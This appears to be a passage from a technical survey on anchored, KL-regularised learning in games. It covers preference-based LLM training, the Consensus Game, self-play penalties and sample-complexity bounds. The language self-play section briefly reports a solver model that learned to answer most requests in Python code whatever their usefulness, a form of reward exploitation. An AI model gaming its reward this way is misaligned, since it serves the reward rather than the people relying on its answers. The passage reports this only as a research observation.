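Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, remove the penalty. They use the optimistic exponential rule and prove that, if some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability, the current policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, at a linear rate after an initial period. In tests on random preference matrices with 10 answers, the policy's exploitability kept falling, while that of methods with a penalty of λ = 0.001 levelled off. MPO and two other methods that solve an inner problem at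 each step failed to converge, perhaps because Chen and colleagues allowed only ten inner steps.

The condition about equilibria is hard to meet with real text. An answer that loses to every other answer has zero probability in every equilibrium, so a single nonsensical option is enough to violate the condition. Chen and colleagues also lacked the computing resources to test the method on a large language model.

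The same paper proves that if the policy converges, it converges to the equilibrium closest to its starting point. So even with this method, the reference model would still determine which of several equally good equilibria a language model reaches, if training starts from the reference.

### Games played at answering time

In a preference game, the payoffs reflect which answers people like. Some other language games reward players only for agreeing, so all the information about what is true or what words mean has to come from the anchor.

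A developer can ask a language model for an answer, or show it an answer and ask whether it is correct, and the results often conflict. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tries to reconcile the two methods by making them players in a game. A generator is privately told whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and picks one from a list. A discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator had. Both score 1 if the guess is right.

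The players could agree that, when the question is where Barack Obama was born, "Nairobi" signals a correct answer and "Honolulu" an incorrect one, and this would be a perfect equilibrium of the game. To avoid it, Jacob and colleagues anchor both players to the language model's original judgements. They run piKL, an algorithm developed for Diplomacy, for 5,000 rounds with λ = 0.1, then rank the answers by either player's final policy. The language model does not change, and all the rounds together take about 0.2 seconds for a question with four options.

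The table gives the percentage of questions that LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model, answered correctly. The plain ranking orders answers by their probability. The generator's anchor adjusts that probability for answers that remain likely even when a developer asks the model for an incorrect one.

| Benchmark | Plain ranking | Generator's anchor | Discriminator's anchor | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
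| MMLU (many subjects) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE Middle (reading) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE High (reading) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On the first five benchmarks, the game scored two to four points higher than the better of the two anchors. On ARC Challenge and RACE, the gain over plain ranking was larger than that, but much of it came from the generator's anchor alone. On HHH, where the discriminator was good and the generator poor, the game lowered the discriminator's score towards the generator's. Setting λ to 1 for the discriminator and 0.01 for the generator raised the score to 70.6, but a developer would need to know in advance which player to trust. On school mathematics problems, the game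 scored 23.0%, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote among the same sampled solutions, a difference within the margin of error.

An anchor cannot correct the players if both start out favouring the same wrong answer. *Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) builds on a later version of the game designed to prevent such collusion. That version accepts only equilibria that keep correct and incorrect answers sufficiently separate, and stops when both players rank the candidate answers in the same order.

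The same approach can model how people interpret words. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) describes a game in which a speaker chooses an expression for a meaning and a listener guesses the meaning. Any code that the two share works equally well, including one that calls a blue patch "purple" and a purple patch "green". The anchors are the words' default meanings.

Suppose the defaults allow "some" to mean either "some but not all" or "all". A speaker who means "all" can say "all" instead, but one who means "not all" has only "some". So "not all" is the better guess for a listener who hears "some". Speakers who mean "all" then have less reason to say "some", which strengthens the listener's guess. The equilibrium reproduces the usual reading of "Avery ate some of the cookies", which is that Avery didn't eat them all. If some expressions take more effort than others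 and some meanings are rarer than others, the model also predicts that people use a roundabout phrase such as "got the car to start" for an unusual event.

Across four sets of human judgements about meaning, the model's predictions correlated at 0.960 with people's ratings. The default meanings alone reached 0.736, and the standard model, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other in turn, reached 0.951. In a larger test, the listener had to identify which of three colours a person had described. The model was right 83.6% of the time, the default listener 83.3%, and a listener based on a best response to the defaults 74.3%. The anchor evidently prevented a large loss of accuracy in the colour test, but the game improved on the default listener by only 0.3 percentage points.

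### Self-play with and without the penalty

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the penalty in preference training. It adds different penalties to SPPO, a self-play method that uses the exponential rule with no pull towards a fixed reference. A preference model with 0.4 billion parameters judged the answers during training. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and the win rate is corrected for their length. Self-BLEU measures how much wording a model's answers to the same prompt share, so a lower value means more variety.

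| Penalty | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| KL(π, τ) | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL(π, τ) and KL(τ, π) | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 0.714 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 0.739 |

The version without a penalty got worse after the third round, and its best result in nine rounds was 29.2%. With other base models, the best penalty raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% for LLaMA-8B and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B. Tang and colleagues also report better results on two other benchmarks and higher scores from a reward model that rates qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. They tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours the anchored versions.

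The KL(π, τ) penalty increased variety, even though it has a reputation for concentrating a policy on a few answers. Tang and colleagues explain that a reference model trained on varied text already has many good ways to answer, and pulling the policy towards that model preserves them. In their toy example, self-play without a penalty collapsed onto one of several equally good answers. Using KL(τ, π) instead mainly made Mistral's answers shorter.

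A KL penalty does not always keep language sensible. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both a challenger, which writes difficult instructions, and a solver, which follows them. The solver receives the reward model's score, and the challenger receives a higher reward when the solver does badly. Kuba and colleagues penalise both roles for moving away from the reference model, partly to stop the challenger from writing meaningless text that confuses the solver.

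Play still degenerated in some runs despite the KL penalty. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that was useful. The researchers then had the reference model grade each exchange for quality and added the grade to both players' rewards, after which training could continue indefinitely. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B, the version with these grades won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model, the version without them 40.1%, and ordinary training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, 40.9%. The study included no run without the KL penalty, so the penalty's contribution can't be measured.

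In self-play, the penalty for moving away from the reference model can be the only training signal left. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyses self-play with GRPO, a training method that compares each output's reward with the average of its group. If a program scores the same output as both players of a zero-sum game, the output receives a reward of r in one role and −r in the other. When both rewards are in the same group, their effects cancel exactly, leaving only the penalty. Using separate groups or separate copies of the model avoids this.

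Self-play can also matter more than the choice of penalty. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on zero-sum language games and found that their reasoning kept improving in self-play, while training against fixed opponents failed. Munos and colleagues' model that trained only against the reference also did poorly, as did MPO without self-play.

### Should the reference stay?

The two sides of this dispute tested different problems. Chen and colleagues knew the preference matrix exactly, so any distance from its equilibrium was an error. Tang and colleagues used a small preference model to stand in for people, and the exact equilibrium of a flawed preference model may be a bad policy.

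One of Tang and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the anchor partly makes up for such flaws. With LLaMA-8B, anchored training with the small preference model performed about as well as unanchored training with an 8-billion-parameter preference model. If this is the anchor's main benefit, developers will have less reason to use one as preference models improve. They might still want one to preserve variety, or behaviour that the preference model does not assess.

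The reference can also make good answers hard to find. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a common method in which a model repeatedly samples its own answers, receives a judgement of which is better, and learns from the result. When λ is small and the reference gives an excellent answer a very low probability, this method may take exponentially many rounds to find it.

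Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of one in a billion, and that this answer would win every comparison with the others, while the others are all equally good. At λ = 0.02, the regularised equilibrium gives this answer 98.6% of the time. But a learner that starts from the reference model would need to sample about a billion answers to get it once, unless training on other answers happened to make it more likely. Removing the penalty would not help, because the learner would still start by sampling from the reference model.

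## Does an anchor reduce the data needed to learn an equilibrium?

Most of the learners described so far could play an unlimited number of games. Others have only n records to learn from, for example because each game requires a person to compare two answers. Each record lists the actions that the players chose and a noisy measurement of the payoff. The learner estimates the payoffs, computes an equilibrium of the estimated game and plays it in the real one. The statistical question is how large n must be to ensure that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. The anchor is given in advance, so n does not include the data used to build it, such as records of human driving.

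The error in an average of n noisy measurements typically shrinks as 1/√n. The usual bounds on exploitability shrink at the same rate, so halving the error takes four times as many records. With a KL penalty, the error can shrink as 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many.

### Why the loss is quadratic

For example, suppose that in a single decision action A is worth 0.05 more than action B, but the learner's estimates wrongly put B ahead by 0.05. Without an anchor, the learner picks B and loses 0.05. With a uniform anchor and λ = 0.5, the ideal policy plays A with probability 0.525, and the misinformed learner plays it with probability 0.475. Its anchored objective is only 0.0025 below the maximum. If the true and estimated differences are both ten times smaller, the loss without an anchor falls tenfold, to 0.005, while the anchored loss falls a hundredfold, to 0.000025.

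The closed-form solution explains the difference. The loss of any policy π is exactly λ · KL(π, π°), where π° is the ideal anchored policy. Using estimated values Q̂ instead of Q changes the log-probabilities by (Q̂ − Q)/λ, apart from a constant. If no estimate is off by more than e, the divergence is at most e²/(2λ²), and so

loss ≤ e²/(2λ).

Since the error e shrinks as 1/√n, the loss with the penalty shrinks as 1/(λn). Without the penalty, the best policy jumps from one action to the other when their estimated values cross, and the loss is proportional to e.

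However, the anchored learner has an easier target. In the first example, its payoff is 0.026 lower than from always playing A, but even the ideal anchored policy's payoff is 0.024 lower.

In a game, the opponent's policy also comes from the estimates, so errors in them move the equilibrium. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) bounds this movement for one-step zero-sum games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Let d be the total change in the two players' probabilities. Let E be the largest error in the estimated payoff of any action against an opponent who plays the true regularised equilibrium. The penalty's effect, which draws the true and estimated equilibria together, is at least λd²/2. The payoff errors' effect, which separates them, is at most E · d. The first cannot exceed the second, so d ≤ 2E/λ. Errors cancel for outcomes where both players depart from equilibrium, because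 one player's gain is the other's loss.

Combining this with the quadratic loss gives an exploitability in the anchored game of order (1/λ + 1/λ³) · C/n, where C measures how well the records cover the game. The algorithm just fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the anchored game.

Earlier methods used pessimism, which means lowering the estimated payoff of actions with few records so that the learner does not favour an action just because its payoff was overestimated. Zhang and colleagues explain that the standard proof for these methods reduces the whole loss to the gap between true and lowered payoffs. That gap is proportional to the estimation error, so the proof guarantees only a 1/√n rate, even when the game includes a KL penalty.

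### Games with several steps

In a Markov game, the players move through a series of states. At each step both choose an action, and the two actions together determine the payoff and the chances of each next state. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn such games, with H steps, from n recorded playthroughs. Its first algorithm, ROSE, works backwards from the last step. At each step it uses least squares to estimate the payoff plus the value of the next state, solves the resulting anchored game, and passes the value of that solution to the step before.

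Their second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces the exact solver with T updates of magnetic mirror descent, with steps that shrink over time. Its error is at most of order

(H⁵/λ + H⁹/λ³) · C/n + H⁴/(λ√T),

ignoring logarithms. The second term costs computation but no data.

The theorem's condition can hold only if the anchor never randomises. It amounts to 1/λ + log(1/τ_min) ≤ 1/(4H²), where τ_min is the anchor's smallest positive probability. If the anchor ever mixes two or more actions, τ_min is at most 1/2, so the left side is at least 0.69, while the right side is never more than 0.25. If the anchor never randomises, the KL(π, τ) penalty forces the learner to copy it exactly. The one-step theorem has no such condition, so its 1/n rate stands, but for longer games this proof establishes the rate only when the learner has to copy the anchor.

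### Learning while playing

A learner that chooses its own games faces a related problem. Its regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the exploitability of the policies it computed. Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, measure this regret in the anchored game. Their algorithm for matrix games, OMG, repeats four steps:

1. Fit the payoff matrix to all the results so far, and compute its regularised equilibrium.
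2. Make two optimistic copies of the matrix, one for each player, by shifting uncertain payoffs in that player's favour.
3. Compute each player's anchored best response to the other's equilibrium policy, using the player's own optimistic matrix.
4. Play two games, each with one player's optimistic response against the other's equilibrium policy, and record the payoffs.

The optimism leads the players towards outcomes they know little about, so the theorem doesn't need to assume anything about what the data cover. It does assume that payoffs are a linear function of d known features. After T rounds, regret is at most of order d√T or d² · log²T/λ, whichever is smaller.

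The logarithm arises because a penalty can make regret grow with the sum of the squared uncertainties about payoffs, instead of the sum of the uncertainties themselves, as it does without a penalty. After t rounds, the uncertainty is roughly 1/√t. Over 10,000 rounds, these uncertainties add up to about 200, but their squares add up to only about 10. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for a single player choosing among K actions, where regret grows as K · log²T/λ.

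Nayak and colleagues also cover Markov games, with a regret of order d³H⁷ · log²T/λ. Longer games bring a new difficulty. The opponent's penalty counts as the player's gain, so a player could steer the game towards states where the opponent strays far from its anchor, and collect more than the game's payoffs could provide. The algorithm limits this by having at least one player follow an equilibrium of the estimated game, where the penalties cannot grow too large, and it adds a larger bonus for uncertainty. Unlike the theorem for recorded games, this result allows anchors that randomise.

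### What the records must cover

A learner with fixed records cannot try an action that nobody played. To confirm an equilibrium, it needs to know what each player would get by deviating while the others keep their strategies fixed. In a two-player game with 100 actions each and an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, it needs records of 199 of the 10,000 possible outcomes. Which 199 it needs depends on the equilibrium, so nobody can check in advance whether the records are sufficient.

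In their work on α-potential games, Chen and Zhang replace this condition with one about the anchor. The records must cover every case where one player takes any action and the others follow their anchors. A designer can check this, or ensure it by recording games in which every player follows their anchor. If those anchors give every action a probability of at least 1%, each relevant outcome is at most 100 times rarer in the records than in the cases they must cover.

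This is enough because the penalty keeps the equilibrium near the anchor. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the anchored formula never raises an action's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/λ). Records of opponents who follow their anchors therefore also carry information about opponents at equilibrium, but less of it. With m players, the required number of records can grow by a factor of exp((m − 1)/λ):

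| Pull strength λ | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The true factor is often smaller. No probability can exceed 1, so an opponent's policy also cannot raise an action's probability by more than a factor of 1/τ_min, where τ_min is the anchor's smallest action probability. For a uniform anchor over ten actions, the factor is at most 10 per opponent however weak the pull, though the combined limit still grows exponentially with the number of players. This limit helps little when the anchor is a language model, because the model gives most possible answers a minute probability.

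The zero-sum bound of Zhang and colleagues contains no explicit exponential, but its constant C relies on the records covering play around the unknown equilibrium. If a designer knows only that the records cover the anchor, C itself contains a similar exponential.

### More than two players

In an **α-potential game**, the change in a single function matches, to within α, what any player gains by changing its own policy. In potential games such as the stag hunt, α is zero. Every finite game fits this definition if α is large enough, so α measures how far a game is from having an exact potential.

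Chen and Zhang treat one-step games of this kind. They assume that the records cover the anchor and that the set of payoff functions they fit includes the true one. In their algorithm OPMD, each player estimates its own payoffs from the records and then runs magnetic mirror descent against the others' current policies. The output is the set of policies from a randomly chosen update. The players' total possible gain in the anchored game is at most of order

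m√m/√T + mα + m · exp((m − 1)/λ) · C/(λn).

To keep the first term as small as 1/n, T must be about n². With 1,000 records, that means about a million updates. The middle term never shrinks, so with five players and α = 0.02, the guarantee cannot fall below 0.1, however many records there are.

A companion algorithm, ROPE, computes the equilibrium of the estimated game exactly, and its bound has no α term. The potential therefore makes the equilibrium easier to compute rather than reducing the data needed. Chen and Zhang's other paper, on general-sum games, supports this reading. Given a solver for regularised Nash equilibria, the error shrinks as 1/n without any potential. Their efficient algorithm finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its error bound shrinks as 1/√n.

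The two rates differ because estimation errors largely cancel at a Nash equilibrium but not at a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player's apparent gain from deviating is the value of its best response minus the value of its current play, and the learner estimates both. At a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, the player's current play is already a best response, so an error in the payoffs shifts both values equally and only squared errors remain. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player who deviates no longer correlates its choices with the other players' choices, so the two values average the errors over different outcomes and the errors don't cancel.

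### When the target is a Nash equilibrium

All these fast rates measure the distance to the regularised equilibrium. In the original game, a player may be able to gain up to λ · log(1/τ_min) more, and no amount of data removes this bias while λ stays fixed. A learner that wants a Nash equilibrium must weaken the pull as the records accumulate, which makes the statistical error larger. If K/(λn) is the statistical error and L is the sum of log(1/τ_min) over the players, the total is at most

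K/(λn) + λL.

The best choice is λ = √(K/(Ln)), which gives 2√(KL/n). **The error is back to 1/√n.**

The sample sizes of Nayak and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs the smaller of 1/ε² and 1/(λε) samples. With a uniform anchor over ten actions, λ can be at most 0.0043 if each player's possible gain in the original game is to stay below 0.01. At ε = 0.01, 1/(λε) is then at least about 23,000, while 1/ε² is 10,000, so the penalty does not reduce the number of samples needed.

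The other bounds do worse if a designer applies them this way. With a statistical error of order 1/(λ³n), the best choice of λ leaves a total error of order n^(−1/4). With a factor of exp(1/λ), the error shrinks only as 1/log n, so halving it means squaring the number of records. A simpler argument avoids these slow rates, so they are weaknesses of the bounds. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) splits the error in the original game into a regularisation bias and a term that is at most twice the largest error in the payoff matrix, whatever λ is. Letting λ shrink quickly then gives an error of order 1/√n, as long as the data cover the whole matrix.

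No method can improve on 1/√n in every game. If two actions differ in value by 1/√n and the measurements are noisy, a learner with n records still has a substantial chance of choosing the worse one. Resetting the anchor, as R-NaD does, cannot help either, because it removes the bias only by moving to a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. That equilibrium is still wrong by an amount proportional to the estimation error. In an easier game, where the best action is clearly better than the others, a learner without an anchor soon stops making mistakes, so it doesn't need the faster rate.

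A well-chosen anchor could still reduce the data needed. If the anchor is close to a Nash equilibrium, the bias can be far below λ · log(1/τ_min), so the designer can keep the pull strong and use fewer records. The theorems do not capture this saving because their rates depend on how well the records cover the game, not on how close the anchor is to an equilibrium.
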